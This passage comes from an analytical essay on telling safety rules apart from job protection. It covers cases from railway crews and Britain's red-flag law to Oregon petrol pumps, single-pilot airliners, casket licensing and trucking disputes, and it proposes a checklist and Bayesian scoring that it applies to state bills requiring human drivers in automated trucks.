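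The cost of the rule therefore depends on whether a railroad can get permission. The railroads called the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy", but the court said they hadn't supported this claim. They may still find it hard to meet, because the one-person trains on small railroads are little evidence of how safely one person could run a three-mile freight train. The FRA requires annual safety data from railroads that get special approval, which would help later applicants once a first railroad has been approved.

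More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 public comments supported the rule. That partly reflects how well its supporters organised, since a conductor has far more reason to comment than someone who might save a few cents on freight. The president of the largest rail union praised the rule for its safety benefits and as "historic for SMART-TD members and all rail labor", according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)*. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* says the agency acted "under the guise of safety". Neither statement shows whether the rule prevents accidents, but the rule's exit condition gives railroads a way to find out, which the Arkansas law did not.

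### Walking ahead of steam engines in Britain

Steam engines damaged British roads and bridges with their weight and frightened horses, which could bolt and injure people. The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited the engines to 10 miles per hour in open country and 5 in towns. A second Act in 1865 lowered the limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of three, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*. One of the three had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people on horseback and signal to the driver when to stop.

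No established trade of flag-carriers existed to lobby for this rule. Railways and coach owners stood to gain from slow competitors, and later writers often suspect their influence, but the flag-carrier's duties fit the danger from frightened horses. The UK Parliament's *Tramways (Ireland) Amendment Act, 1871* addressed the same danger by restricting how drivers operated steam trams. Drivers could never sound the whistle, and they could not open the cylinder taps, which let out steam, within sight of anyone in charge of a horse.

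In 1878 the UK Parliament stopped requiring the flag in England and let the person walk 20 yards ahead of the vehicle, with a duty to help horses pass. But it kept the speed limits. By the 1890s these also applied to new petrol cars, which weighed much less than traction engines and did less damage to the road. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from the older rules. It required them to carry a bell, and a lamp at night, and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour.

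The restrictions on heavy engines lasted longer, and so did the risk of damage from them. In 1916 the trade magazine Commercial Motor still listed an 1878 rule that barred locomotives wider than 9 feet or heavier than 14 tons unless the county gave permission.

Nobody counted the accidents prevented by having a person walk ahead of each vehicle. That rule was about frightened horses, but cars later proved dangerous in a different way. Britain's first national count, for 1926, recorded nearly 4,900 road deaths, and few of these can have involved a frightened horse. The old limits would have prevented most of the deaths, but only by making cars almost useless. Parliament had removed the rule long before it had good rules for cars, and compulsory driving tests did not begin until 1935.

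### Petrol pumps in Oregon

Oregon's legislators cited safety when they banned self-service petrol in 1951. In section 480.315 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, which justifies the ban, the legislature first claims that trained attendants reduce the risk of fire. Its other reasons include slippery pavements in Oregon's wet weather.

Further down the list, the legislature declares that self-service "contributes to unemployment, particularly among young people". Few laws combine risk regulation and job protection so openly. The same section of the Oregon Revised Statutes also says that self-service has reduced the number of petrol stations offering repairs, causes discomfort to disabled and elderly people, and doesn't lead to lasting price cuts.

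Oregon's ban on self-service gasoline did not follow the fire risk closely. The 2015 text of the ban, *Operation of gasoline dispensing device by public prohibited*, exempts aviation fuel, though aviation gasoline also catches fire easily. Pilots may be more careful than drivers, but the legislature could have dealt with careless drivers more directly. A 1995 bill, *Relating to dispensing of Class 1 flammable liquids*, would have replaced the ban with safety rules written by the State Fire Marshal. It would also have required staffed self-service stations to fill disabled customers' tanks at the self-service price. The ban remained in place even though the bill addressed both fire and access, but the bill did nothing to protect attendants' jobs.

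Most other states had allowed self-service for decades. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes US fire statistics, estimated that petrol stations had about 4,000 fires a year between 2014 and 2018, and that these killed about three people a year. Even if self-service had caused all of these deaths, Oregon's share by population would be about one death every 25 years.

A 2023 proposal, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Relating to the dispensing of Class 1 flammable liquids*, would have repealed both the ban on self-service and the findings that justified it. Oregon instead allowed self-service with conditions. Under *ORS § 480.332*, a station can't have more self-service pumps than attended ones. The Oregon Revised Statutes also require at least one person to provide attended service and each self-service pump to have an automatic nozzle.

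The nozzle reduces spills, which addresses the fire risk. Reserving half the pumps for attended service does little for safety at the other half. It does help people who can't fill their own tanks, but one attended pump might be enough for them, so job protection better explains the size of the quota.

The state also has a separate self-service rule for 20 rural counties (*ORS § 480.341*). Petrol is just as flammable there, and the nearest fire engine may be further away, but staffing a remote station with few customers costs a lot. The legislature seems to have adjusted the rule to the cost of labour rather than to the danger.

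### One pilot or two

Airliners once carried radio operators, navigators and flight engineers, but airlines removed them from the cockpit as equipment took over their work. The main American pilots' union fought to keep a third crew member until 1981, when a presidential task force found that two pilots could safely fly the new jets. Fatal accidents became rarer in the following decades, for many reasons, so there is no sign that the union was right about the danger of flying with only two pilots.

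Some in the industry now want to remove one of the two remaining pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied both having a single pilot fly the cruise while the other rests and having only one pilot on board. A research group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the work, according to the aviation magazine FLYER, so neither airlines nor pilots' unions ran the study.

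Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested how the first version affected pilots' workload, awareness and decisions in simulators, both in normal flight and when equipment failed. The project concluded that, with current cockpits, one pilot cannot be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). A lone pilot may fall ill or doze off, and has nobody to catch mistakes (AFM.aero, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

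A rule of thumb in aviation medicine shows how much a second pilot may matter. Suppose a pilot has a 1% chance of sudden incapacity in a year, which is about one in a million per hour. With two pilots, this is most dangerous in the 10% or so of a flight near take-off and landing, and the other pilot might fail to take over in one case out of 100. The risk of a crash from this cause is then

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

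If an aircraft has only one pilot and that pilot is incapacitated, it will crash unless it can land itself. To be as safe as an aircraft with two pilots, it would have to land successfully in 999 out of 1,000 such emergencies. It would also have to do everything else the second pilot does, such as catching errors.

Pilots' unions have reason to welcome EASA's finding, since single-pilot airliners would need fewer pilots. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* describes them as concerned about both safety and job security. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, cites the finding but also doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level.

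EASA's finding supports the unions' claim about today's aircraft, but not a permanent ban. AVweb reports that the agency will reconsider once cockpits have systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups. If an aircraft passed demanding tests of these systems, a union that still objected would have a much weaker safety argument.

Even with two pilots on board, leaving one alone in the cockpit can be dangerous. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on it. EASA then recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, but in 2016 it let airlines drop this practice if they assessed the risks and managed them in other ways.

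### Devices, people and rules that outlive their hazard

| Case | Main danger cited | Main known supporters | What the rule required | Evidence on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US couplers, 1893 | Crushed workers | Unions, reformers | A safer device | Deaths per worker fell by about 60% |
| Firemen on diesels | Collisions, collapsed engineers | Unions | A person | No clear effect on safety |
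| US train crews, 2024 | Human error, emergencies | Unions, regulator | A person, with an exit condition | Plausible, but no clear accident data |
| British Locomotive Acts | Frightened horses | Unclear | A person and low speeds | Fitted early engines better than light cars |
| Oregon petrol | Fire | Legislators who also cited jobs | A person | Fire deaths are rare |
| European airliners | Illness, fatigue, errors | Regulator, pilots' unions | A second pilot | One pilot not shown to be as safe |

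The coupler law had an advantage over the crew rules because it required a device that separated workers from the danger, without requiring anyone to keep employing them. It also came close to a performance standard, because it described what the coupler had to do and didn't name Janney's design. Railroads paid for the equipment and could then benefit from any labour it saved. Requiring a device doesn't guarantee good motives, however, because it can also protect jobs, as the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments did for some coal miners.

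A person can handle situations that nobody designed a device for, such as a child who ignores a train's horn. But wages are a permanent cost, and people whose jobs depend on a rule requiring them have a reason to defend it. A person's contribution is also harder to measure than a device's. The coupler law was meant to reduce a specific type of accident, while a fireman might help prevent many types, each only rarely.

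Laws can require a person for safety as well as to protect jobs. Under the British flag rule, for example, someone walking ahead could warn riders in a way that early steam engines could not. The test is whether the person does a necessary task that the machine can't. Regulators have listed such tasks for two-person crews and two pilots, so engineers know which tasks to automate and it is possible to check whether the requirement is still useful.

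A safety rule is more likely to outlast the hazard it addresses if it requires a particular worker rather than a task. Arkansas required a fireman on trains, so the job survived the end of steam locomotives, and its defenders pointed to the fireman's other duties. A requirement that someone tend the furnace would have ended with the furnaces. Oregon's legislature also had reasons for keeping gas station attendants that had nothing to do with fire. Such reasons can be true, but each needs its own evidence, separate from evidence of the original danger.

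Setting a condition for lifting the limit could prevent this, but only if someone can meet it. EASA has named the equipment it wants, while the FRA has set a standard of equal safety that large railroads may struggle to show they meet without a trial. A law that required a human driver in every self-driving truck, however well the truck drove, would be more like the Arkansas law than the EASA or FRA approach.

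### Why foolish rules are easier to remember

The red flag requirement is probably the most famous of these rules. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* quotes the 1865 Act under the heading "Red Flag Silliness". Parliament dropped the national requirement in England several years before Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, though people often tell the story as one about early motorists.

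Successful rules are retold less often than foolish ones, which stay funny long after their repeal. Railway workers once had to stand between moving cars, but few people now know this because automatic couplers ended the practice. The 1969 coal mine safety law isn't a popular example of regulation either, though miners still face the dangers it addressed.

People can badly overestimate how often restrictions on technology fail if they remember foolish rules more readily than useful ones. Suppose 80 of 100 past rules were useful and 20 were foolish, and people remember 5% of the useful ones and half of the foolish ones. They will remember four useful rules and ten foolish ones, and may conclude that most restrictions are foolish when only a fifth of them were.

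Disasters distort memory in the other direction, because people remember the 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic but hardly anyone hears about a one-person train that arrives safely. The six cases here are also well known partly because people fought over them, so they can't show what share of all restrictions was justified.

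## How to test a rule for a hidden protective purpose

Judges and trade tribunals sometimes have to decide whether a rule's stated safety purpose hides the real one. They rarely have decades of results to study, and they can't read legislators' minds. Most have relied on the rule's text, exemptions and drafting history, which anyone can examine.

### Iowa's ban on long trucks

By the 1970s, Iowa was the only state in the West or Midwest that generally banned 65-foot "doubles" (trucks with two trailers). It allowed 60-foot doubles and 55-foot trucks with one trailer. Freight companies had to use these shorter trucks, take the trailers through Iowa one at a time, or drive around the state. This cost them about $12.6 million a year.

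Iowa defended the ban as a safety measure. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp* (1981), six of the nine justices found it unconstitutional. The company that sued had compared its own trucks on identical routes in 1978, with each type driving 56 million miles:

| | 55-foot singles | 65-foot doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 106 |
| Injuries | 27 | 17 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

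Iowa's own statistician admitted that this was "moderately strong evidence" that singles had a higher injury rate. The comparison may have made doubles look safer than they were, because driving them paid better and so attracted more experienced drivers. But Iowa presented no witness who thought that 65-foot doubles were more dangerous overall.

The exemptions also fitted the safety argument badly, because none of their conditions made a long vehicle safer. Cities on the state line could adopt the neighbouring state's longer limit. Iowa's truck manufacturers could get permits to ship trucks up to 70 feet long, and an oversized mobile home could use the roads if it came from Iowa or was going to an Iowa resident.

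The ban's history also suggested a protective purpose. In 1974 the legislature voted to allow 65-foot doubles, but Governor Robert Ray vetoed the bill, partly because it would give "a great advantage" to trucking firms from other states. Ray also feared that thousands more trucks would cause more accidents in Iowa. The ban may have prevented some of those accidents, but only by sending trucks on longer routes through other states, often on more dangerous roads. The director of Iowa's transportation department conceded that allowing the longer trucks would mean fewer accidents nationally.

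Four of the six justices weighed the ban's safety benefit, which they considered illusory, against the burden on trade between states. The other two, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, thought the comparison of trucks was irrelevant. They looked at why Iowa's lawmakers had kept the ban, concluded that the aim was to keep out through traffic, and held that a state may not make its own roads safer by making its neighbours' roads more dangerous.

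Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, agreed that a safety rule is a pretext if its benefits are trivial and its burden on trade is great. But he thought a court should ask whether limiting length makes trucks safer, rather than whether a 65-foot truck is more dangerous than a 60-foot one. A 55-foot truck might be clearly safer than a 105-foot one even if no single five-foot increase made a measurable difference. If courts judged each increase separately, a company could defeat the limit through ten lawsuits, each over another five feet.

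Rehnquist also doubted that a legislature has one "actual" purpose. He imagined a bill that passes 40 to 20, with ten legislators voting for it for safety reasons and ten for protectionist reasons. If either group had voted no, the vote would have tied 30–30 and the bill would have failed. Both purposes were necessary, so it makes little sense to look for the real one. A more useful test is which purpose better explains each part of the text.

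### Caskets and the right to protect a trade

The US Constitution limits how far states can obstruct interstate trade, so the Supreme Court examined Iowa's evidence closely. A law that restricts business within one state usually faces a much easier test, called rational basis review. The law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and its challengers must rule out every conceivable justification.

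Three federal appeals courts have applied this test to laws that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. Tennessee created its licence in 1951 but didn't extend it to casket sales until 1972. Applicants needed two years of training, and students at the state's only accredited mortuary school testified that caskets and urns made up no more than 5% of the course. Funeral homes marked up caskets by 250 to 600%.

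In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit struck down a 1972 Tennessee amendment that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. Tennessee argued that a leaking casket could spread disease. The judges replied that state law didn't require a casket at all, and that a family could use a homemade one or one given to them by a friend. Tennessee had no standards for choosing caskets, and there was no evidence that funeral directors sold more protective ones. If the legislature was worried about fraud, it could have applied its rules on funeral directors' conduct to casket shops without making the shopkeepers train as funeral directors. The judges concluded that the amendment was an attempt to prevent competition.

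Oklahoma required people to embalm 25 bodies before they could get a licence to sell caskets. The Tenth Circuit upheld the law in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). Two of the three judges held that protecting an industry within a state is itself a legitimate aim, unless it violates a specific constitutional provision or federal law. They refused to ask what had motivated the legislature, because the rational-basis test accepts any legitimate purpose the legislature could have had. They also warned that a rule against favouritism would endanger every state law that helps a particular industry in the hope of attracting jobs.

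The third judge, Timothy Tymkovich, voted to uphold the law only because it gave buyers some protection. Oklahoma's funeral board had used it against funeral directors who abused customers. The licensing scheme was also older than competition from internet sellers, so the legislature couldn't have created it solely to keep them out.

In Louisiana, the monks of Saint Joseph Abbey began selling plain wooden caskets after Hurricane Katrina destroyed their timber. They charged $1,500 to $2,000, much less than funeral homes did. The state funeral board, on which funeral directors and embalmers held eight of the nine seats, ordered them to stop. A man who owned several funeral homes then filed a formal complaint against them.

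The Fifth Circuit's *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013) sided with the monks. It held that a legislature may protect a trade if this also serves the public, even if the state's lawyers think of the public benefit only after the law is passed. But protecting a trade is not a legitimate aim by itself, and the justification has to fit the facts. Louisiana didn't regulate the design of caskets, and residents could buy them from sellers in other states. The state's general consumer law already covered dishonest casket sellers, and the Federal Trade Commission had found no evidence that independent sellers were causing significant harm.

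The Supreme Court declined to hear the funeral board's appeal, leaving the disagreement between the appeals courts in place. The courts disagree mostly about what a legislature may do, not about what the casket laws were for. The Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's law without finding that it made buyers safer. A court victory therefore doesn't prove that a rule's purpose is safety, since almost every economic law survives rational basis review. A defeat is more informative, because a rule fails only if it fits its stated purpose very badly.

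### Disguised restrictions on trade

Governments can also keep out foreign competitors by calling them unsafe. Trade agreements often allow safety measures that restrict trade, as long as they aren't "a disguised restriction" on it.

In the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the US promised to let Mexican trucking firms serve the four border states from December 1995. It then refused to process their applications, citing safety. The danger was real. In three weeks of inspections that December and January, officials ordered 56% of the inspected Mexican trucks off the road, compared with 28% of US trucks, according to the Congressional Research Service report *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (2004). But these Mexican trucks worked near the border, and Mexico argued that short-haul firms had less reason to maintain their trucks than long-distance firms.

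Mexico claimed that the US was really responding to pressure from its unions. The NAFTA arbitral panel's *In the Matter of Cross-Border Trucking Services* (2001) ruled unanimously for Mexico without deciding whether this was true. It relied on how the restriction worked:

- The US assessed American and Canadian firms one by one, but refused nearly all Mexican firms as a group, however safe each one was.
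- About 150 firms based in Mexico could operate freely in the US because they claimed majority US ownership.
- Until 1999, US firms could lease Mexican trucks and drivers.
- The US hadn't shown that less restrictive measures would fail to keep its roads safe.
- It was unclear when, if ever, Mexico's safety system would be good enough for the US.

The exemptions damaged the US case in two ways. They weren't based on risk, since a Mexican truck is no safer when an American firm leases it. They also suggested that the US could manage the risk without a general ban.

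The US also stopped Mexicans from owning American firms that carried international cargo within the country. Its representative admitted at the hearing that "this is not a safety case", since the safety argument concerned trucks coming from Mexico. The panel judged the ownership restriction separately and found no justification for it. The provisions of other laws should also be judged separately, because one may reduce a danger while another protects incumbents.

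The NAFTA arbitral panel's ruling still let the US keep out dangerous trucks. US officials could reject individual firms, and could use different inspection procedures for Mexican trucks if they had a good reason. The dispute continued after the ruling. UNCTAD's *CANACAR v. USA* records a 2009 claim in which a Mexican truckers' association sought more than $5 billion and accused the US of failing to comply. The proceedings ended without an award.

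### The European Union's test for regulated professions

The courts and the panel examined existing restrictions, but a directive that the European Union (EU) adopted in 2018 requires member countries to show that a rule limiting who may practise a profession is proportionate before they introduce or change it. A proportionate rule suits its aim and restricts no more than necessary.

The aim must be a public interest, such as health or consumer protection. Purely economic grounds don't count, so an EU country can't justify a restriction by saying that it shields a profession from competition, as Oklahoma could. The government must then consider, among other things:

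- what risks the rule addresses, and whether they affect clients, professionals or third parties;
- why existing rules, such as product safety and consumer law, aren't enough;
- whether it treats similar risks in comparable activities in a similar way;
- whether a less restrictive measure would work, such as protecting a job title without reserving the work;
- how the rule adds to the restrictions that already apply to the profession.

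Where relevant, governments must also consider whether technology has changed how much more professionals know than their clients, because a licence does less good once clients can judge quality for themselves.

The directive requires governments to give checkable reasons for a rule, with figures where possible, and to keep the rule under review after adopting it. But a government largely assesses its own proposal, even when it wants to please a profession, so the test works best if someone outside the government reads the answers critically.

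### What bar exams reveal about licensing boards

Economists have tried to infer a regulator's aims from its decisions. Pagliero (2011) did this for US bar exams in *What is the objective of professional licensing?*

A stricter bar exam may improve legal work, but it also makes lawyers scarcer and raises their pay. A board that cares only about the public should make the exam stricter until the benefit of better work no longer exceeds the harm from scarcity. A board that also wants to raise lawyers' pay will make the exam stricter than that.

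A simplified version of this idea shows how to separate the two aims. Let s be the strictness of the exam, W(s) the total benefit to society and Y(s) lawyers' pay. Suppose the board chooses s to make W + λY as large as possible, where λ is the extra weight it gives to lawyers' pay. At the level it chooses, a slightly stricter exam must leave this total unchanged:

dW/ds + λ × dY/ds = 0, so λ = −(dW/ds) ÷ (dY/ds)

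If making the exam slightly stricter would cost society $4 million and raise lawyers' pay by $10 million, λ is 0.4, which means the board acts as if each extra dollar of lawyers' pay were worth 40 cents more than its value to society. If λ is zero, the board stops making the exam stricter when doing so would no longer help society.

Pagliero's results supported the capture view. The working-paper version reports that boards gave lawyers' salaries a large weight relative to social welfare. The profession has a lot to gain from a strict exam. *Estimating the Returns to Occupational Licensing* (Bamieh, Cintolesi and Pagliero, 2026) found that law graduates in Italy who became lawyers after barely passing the bar exam earned about 50% more as a result.

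This method measures how a board behaves, so it can't distinguish a board that protects incumbents from one that sincerely overestimates the harm done by mediocre lawyers. Both would set the exam standard too high, and λ would look the same. The method also needs data on pay and exam standards, which don't exist for a new bill. Even without those data, a rule that is stricter than the danger justifies, in the direction that benefits incumbents, is a sign of job protection.

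### A checklist of seven questions

These approaches suggest seven questions to ask about a rule:

| Question | Sign of risk regulation | Sign of job protection |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger follow the hazard? | The rule applies where people could get hurt | It applies wherever incumbents work |
| Is there a performance standard or exit condition? | A machine that proves safe enough may do the work | No safety record would be enough |
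| Does the rule cover equally risky human practices? | People and machines face similar standards | People may do what machines may not, at the same risk |
| Who is exempt? | People or uses that pose less risk | Incumbents or locals who pose the same risk |
| Who enforces it? | Officials with no stake in the trade | Members of the protected trade |
| Was a less restrictive means available? | Supporters can explain why it would fail | Supporters never considered it |
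| What did amendments remove? | Restrictions that did little for safety | Safety provisions, while the reserved work stayed |

One test of a rule's trigger is whether the rule would still apply if the harm it is meant to prevent disappeared. Another is whether the same harm occurs where the rule doesn't apply. Oklahoma required a funeral director's licence to sell a casket after a death, but allowed unlicensed agents of funeral directors to sell caskets in advance. This distinction fits the state's argument that grieving customers are vulnerable. But the state let anyone sell urns, which grieving customers also buy.

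Any comparison between a rule for machines and human practices should be fair. Stricter rules for a machine may be justified if it can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, or if nobody yet knows how it fails. But if a rule requires a second check on a machine's work while letting a tired human do the same task alone, the rule's supporters should be able to explain the difference.

As Rehnquist warned, a critic can always propose a slightly less restrictive rule. An alternative should count against a rule only if it would have given about the same protection and officials could realistically enforce it. A state with two inspectors may be unable to inspect every machine. The NAFTA arbitral panel rejected a shortage of safety investigators as an excuse, but the US had known about Mexico's system for years and had signed a treaty with a fixed date, which a legislature facing a new technology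 has not done.

Amendments show what supporters were willing to give up. If a bill starts with safety tests and a rule requiring a human to be present, and legislators remove only the tests, the remaining text fits job protection better than the original did. But they may have removed the tests because they were too expensive or technically unworkable. Amendments that never pass are weaker evidence. A bill to open up casket sales failed in an Oklahoma House committee three times, but most bills fail in committee, for many different reasons.

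### Adding up the signs

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so no single sign settles a rule's purpose. An analyst can combine several signs with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating beliefs. Here it updates the odds that a rule is mainly job protection rather than mainly risk regulation.

For each sign, the likelihood ratio is how common the sign is among rules that mainly protect jobs, divided by how common it is among rules that mainly reduce risk. The formula multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

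final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose a state requires a licensed bridge inspector to be on site whenever a drone inspects a bridge. The law has no exit condition and no performance standard for drones, and a board of bridge inspectors enforces it. All the figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how common these features are:

| Sign | Share of job-protection rules | Share of risk rules | Likelihood ratio |
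|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| No performance standard | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| The trade enforces the rule | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

If both purposes seemed equally likely at first, the starting odds are 1 to 1. The final odds are then 1 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9, or 9 to 1 in favour of job protection, which is a probability of 90%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the signs are independent once we know the rule's purpose, and the first two may not be. A legislature that decides simply to require a person has no need for a performance standard, and without one it has no obvious basis for an exit condition. If both omissions reflect that one choice, we should count them as one sign. Using only the first ratio for the pair gives odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

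The signs may also overlap only partly, in which case the second ratio should compare only rules that already have the first sign. Suppose that among rules without an exit condition, 90% of job-protection rules and 75% of risk rules also lack a performance standard. The second ratio is 90 ÷ 75 = 1.2, and the final odds are 3 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 84%.

Evidence for risk regulation has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds that a rule is meant to protect jobs. If the law also set new standards for human inspectors who work without drones, and this feature were half as common among job-protection rules as among risk regulations, the odds of 4.5 to 1 would fall to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

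The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who thinks only one in five such laws mainly protects jobs would start at odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.5 would bring them to 1.125 to 1, or about 53%. Two people can therefore agree on how much every sign counts and still disagree about the law. If they write down their numbers, they can see whether they disagree about the evidence on this law or about how often such laws mainly protect jobs.

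A result of 82% means there is an 82% probability that the law's main purpose is job protection. It doesn't mean that 82% of the law protects jobs, or that the law has an 82% chance of being useless.

### Why sponsorship is weak evidence

The checklist doesn't include who sponsors a rule, although critics often start there. Workers have a reason to support any safety rule that also keeps them employed, whether the danger is large or small. Suppose a union backs 90% of the job-protection rules that would help its members and 60% of the risk rules that would also help them. Its support would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, enough to raise the probability that a rule is meant to protect jobs from 50% to 60%.

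The dispute over Mexican trucks shows that a rule's supporters can be a misleading guide to its purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Rejects Limits on Mexican Trucks* reports that the Teamsters urged the White House to keep the restriction. Someone who looked only at the union's interest would have missed that more than half of the inspected trucks had failed. But the inspection failures didn't explain the exemptions or the ownership ban, which had nothing to do with the trucks' mechanical condition.

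We can also count the same evidence twice if we treat a law's sponsor and its enforcer as separate signs of job protection. A profession that sponsors a law may well ask for its own board to enforce it, so once we have counted the board, the sponsorship adds little new information.

A sponsor's support for a rule is stronger evidence of concern for safety when the rule goes against the sponsor's interest, as when the railroad unions backed power brakes that threatened brakemen's jobs. Opposing a change that would keep all of a rule's safety benefits but fewer of its jobs can suggest that the sponsor wants to protect jobs.

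### How drafters can game the checklist

Once drafters know the checklist, they can write a protective rule that passes it. They can include an exit condition that no machine could meet, or appoint independent officials and give them no staff. They can also hide a restriction in a definition. Tennessee's 1972 amendment added "the selling of funeral merchandise" to the definition of funeral directing, so every casket shop then needed a licence.

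This makes the signs less informative. In the bridge example, 60% of job-protection rules and 20% of risk rules had no exit condition. If half of the job-protection rules without an exit condition gained a sham one, the share without one would fall to 30%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5. The presence of an exit condition would also be less reassuring. The share of job-protection rules with one would rise from 40% to 70%, while the share of risk rules would stay at 80%. That would move the ratio from 0.5 to about 0.9, which is close to no evidence.

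One way to test a rule is to check whether its provisions could work. If a rule has an exit condition, which sets out when the restriction would end, it should be clear what evidence would satisfy the condition, who could collect that evidence and who would judge it. If the rule bans the trials that would produce the evidence, the condition can't be met. A provision that could hurt incumbent workers is better evidence of a real concern about risk, because someone trying to protect their jobs is less likely to propose it. For example, a rule that expires unless an independent regulator finds a continuing danger puts those jobs at risk if the machine turns out to be safe.

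Opponents of a rule can misuse the checklist too. A company that wants no regulation can call any missing clause a sign of protectionism, even if legislators forgot the clause because they wrote the bill quickly after an accident. One way to test whether the omission was deliberate is to propose the clause as an amendment. Supporters who care mainly about safety should accept a workable exit condition, or explain what evidence of safety would be enough. If they reject every standard, however demanding, the omission probably wasn't an oversight.

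## Laws requiring a human driver in automated vehicles

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a person on board heavy automated vehicles. Colorado's did the same in 2025 and 2026. The governors vetoed all four. Under the checklist, some of the bills' clauses look like risk regulation and others like job protection.

### What the bills required

The table shows the terms of three of the bills. AB 316 is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2023), as amended in April 2023, and the 2025 bill is the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1122* (2025). A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off, or a person switches it off, because of a fault or danger. The DMV is California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated vehicles.

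| | AB 316 (California, 2023) | HB 25-1122 (Colorado, 2025) | HB 26-1286 (Colorado, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 10,001 pounds or more | Commercial vehicles, except light-duty ones | Commercial vehicles of 26,001 pounds or more |
| Person required | A trained operator qualified to drive the vehicle | Anyone with a commercial driver's licence | A driver with the right commercial licence for the vehicle |
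| Where they sit | Anywhere on board | Driver's seat only for hazardous loads | In the cab, in the driver's seat only for hazardous loads |
| Reports by companies | Test crashes within 10 days, disengagements yearly | None | None |
| Official review | DMV report by 2029, or five years after testing began if later | None | State Patrol report by November 2030 |
| End of the rule | No date | No date | September 2031 |

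California's second bill, AB 2286, was nearly identical to the first. According to the bill-tracking site Plural, it extended the yearly reports to trucks in commercial use and moved the earliest deadline for the DMV's report to 2030. None of the four bills covered ordinary robotaxis.

### The arguments and the vetoes

The Teamsters sponsored AB 316 and highway safety advocates backed it, while technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Supporters cited both safety and jobs. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the head of the California Labor Federation accused officials of "trading our safety and jobs" for corporate profits and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). In Colorado, a regional Teamsters council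 said the 2025 bill would stop the automation of jobs and protect drivers and the public, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* (2025).

The industry's main trade group called AB 316 "a preemptive technology ban" that would lock in the existing death toll on California's roads, more than 4,400 in the previous year (quoted in Cannon, 2023, *California driverless truck ban heads to state Senate*). That figure doesn't show how many of those deaths driverless trucks would prevent.

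Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 on the grounds that existing law gave the state enough authority to regulate heavy automated vehicles. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) added that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of such vehicles and that California was the only state still prohibiting them. The DMV had drafted rules to replace that ban.

In his veto letter, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, argued that driver error is the leading cause of accidents and that the 2025 bill might keep out technology that would make roads safer (CDLLife, *Colorado Governor vetoes bill to require a CDL holder*, 2025). The point about driver error is a weak argument for automated vehicles, because people do nearly all the driving and would cause most crashes even if machines drove better. Polis also warned that the bill would create a "first-in-the-nation prohibition", although California's regulations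 still barred heavy automated vehicles at the time.

Both governors said they had offered compromises. Newsom wrote that his office had suggested several rounds of amendments to AB 2286, but he did not describe them. Polis's office had proposed limiting the requirement to cases such as oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous loads, but the proposal was rejected, according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026).

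The narrower Colorado bill would have required a person in some of the vehicles where a crash could do the most harm, but not in ordinary freight trucks, where far more drivers work. Job protection therefore explains its rejection somewhat better than concern about risk does. But those who rejected it may have sincerely believed that any fully loaded truck is too dangerous to run without a driver, and the only account of the negotiations comes from the governor who vetoed the broader bill.

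The bills were popular with Colorado legislators. The 2026 bill passed the House 59–4 and the Senate 27–8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). The Teamsters had backed similar bills around the country "with limited success", according to Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025). In March 2026, the Reason Foundation told Colorado legislators that no state had yet passed a statute banning driverless trucks.

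### California's alternative

California ended its ban on heavy automated vehicles in April 2026. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the DMV had imposed the ban for safety reasons, because heavier vehicles do more damage in a collision.

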